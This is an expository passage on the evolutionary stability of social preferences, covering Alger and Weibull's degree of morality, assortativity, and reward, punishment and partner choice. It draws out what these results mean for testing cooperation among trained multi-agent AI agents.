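Recognition can be rare as long as it is reliable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, discusses Dekel and colleagues' finding that a signal that fully reveals a partner's preferences can upset a strict equilibrium even if players rarely receive it. In a strict equilibrium, such as mutual defection here, any player who deviates does worse. Pardo shows that an almost uninformative signal can't upset such an equilibrium, however often players receive it. With a poor signal, newcomers would cooperate with defectors nearly as often as with one another, and while newcomers are rare, most players they meet are defectors.

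High earnings also don't prove that an agent has a social preference. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* shows that if players can commit to actions regardless of what they believe about their partner, other-regarding preferences are no longer the only stable strategy. A fixed rule can achieve the same result. A frozen agent is committed to its policy in a similar way, so responding well to its partners doesn't prove that it cares about them.

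### Who meets whom

If preferences are hidden and players meet at random, selfishness is stable whenever a selfish player has a single best reply to other selfish players. Alger and Weibull show that this changes when similar players meet more often than by chance. They measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, $\sigma$, which is the probability that a newcomer's partner is another newcomer when newcomers are very rare. It is zero under random matching and one half between siblings who each inherit their values from a randomly chosen parent.

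The preference that Alger and Weibull find to be stable mixes self-interest with a question about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. If $\pi(x,y)$ is the material payoff from playing $x$ against $y$, a player with this preference maximises

$$u_\kappa(x,y)=(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x),$$

where $\kappa$ is the degree of morality. At $\kappa=0$ the player is selfish, and at $\kappa=1$ it chooses whatever would be best if its partner made the same choice.

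The stable degree of morality equals $\sigma$, for a fairly simple reason. Suppose the residents play $x$ and a few newcomers play $y$. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability $\sigma$ and a resident otherwise, so it earns

$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(y,x)+\sigma\,\pi(y,y)$$

on average. This is the same expression as $u_\sigma(y,x)$. If the residents' own strategy is already the only one that maximises it, newcomers who play anything else earn less.

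In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a few cooperators among defectors earn $3\sigma$ each, while the defectors earn about 1. Cooperation can therefore spread if $\sigma$ is above 1/3. With other payoffs, players may settle on partial cooperation. Alger and Weibull give a version with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for a lone defector and 2 for its victim. In that version, players always defect if their morality is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. At 1/2, the level for siblings, they cooperate two thirds of the time.

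In another of their examples, business students form partnerships after graduating. A new course changes the ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, and graduates pick a partner from their own class half the time. A changed student's classmate has a 39/99 chance of also being changed, so $\sigma$ is half of that, or about 0.2. That is too low for cooperation to survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1.

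But if graduates can see which class a partner came from, even though they still can't see anyone's ethics, they can cooperate with classmates and defect with everyone else. Among classmates $\sigma$ is 39/99, or about 0.39, which is high enough. Agents that mostly meet others from their own training run are in a similar position. Agents that meet strangers at random have a $\sigma$ near zero, so a good score within their own group is weak evidence of whether their preferences would survive outside it.

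*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, a later paper, gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's central result and a way to repair it. It also shows that the result fails if players can settle on equilibria in which they take different roles. This exception matters for Cleanup, where groups often do best when some agents clean and others eat.

Alger and Weibull themselves describe a case where acting as everyone should act helps a partner less than acting selfishly. Two players earn something only if they choose different actions, with 2 points for the one who chooses A and 1 for the one who chooses B. In a country where everyone chooses A, everyone earns nothing. A fully moral visitor chooses at random, because that would be best if everyone did it, and so gives its partner 1 point on average. A selfish visitor always chooses B to earn 1 point, and its partner gets 2. The selfish visitor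 helps more because it adapts to what the others are doing.

### Partners who adapt and partners who choose

Social preferences can also survive when groups form at random and nobody can see anyone's preferences, as long as players adjust their behaviour to their group. *Carrot or Stick* (Herold, 2010) shows this for players who interact within separate groups, both for preferences for rewarding friendly behaviour and for preferences for punishing hostile behaviour. Unshaped learners adjust to their group in mixed training, which is one reason a punishing agent can succeed there and fail with frozen strangers.

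In Herold's model, preferences for rewarding survive only alongside selfish ones, while preferences for punishing either vanish or take over. This may be because, as more partners behave well, a rewarder gives up more to reward them and a punisher gives up less because there is less to punish. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) also finds that a built-in incentive to retaliate can be successful, even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the harm that provoked it.

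Agents can also protect themselves by choosing their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), the preferences that prevail combine a concern for efficiency with favouritism towards players of the same type. When players can't see one another's types, the favouritism has to take a stronger form, which the paper calls parochialism.

A preference can therefore help agents earn high payoffs partly by leading them to shut others out, as two of Baker's agents did when they kept a third away from the food. A tester who judges agents by material payoff should let them meet willing partners from outside their group and record what those partners earn. Otherwise, the tester could mistake skill at excluding strangers for skill at cooperating.
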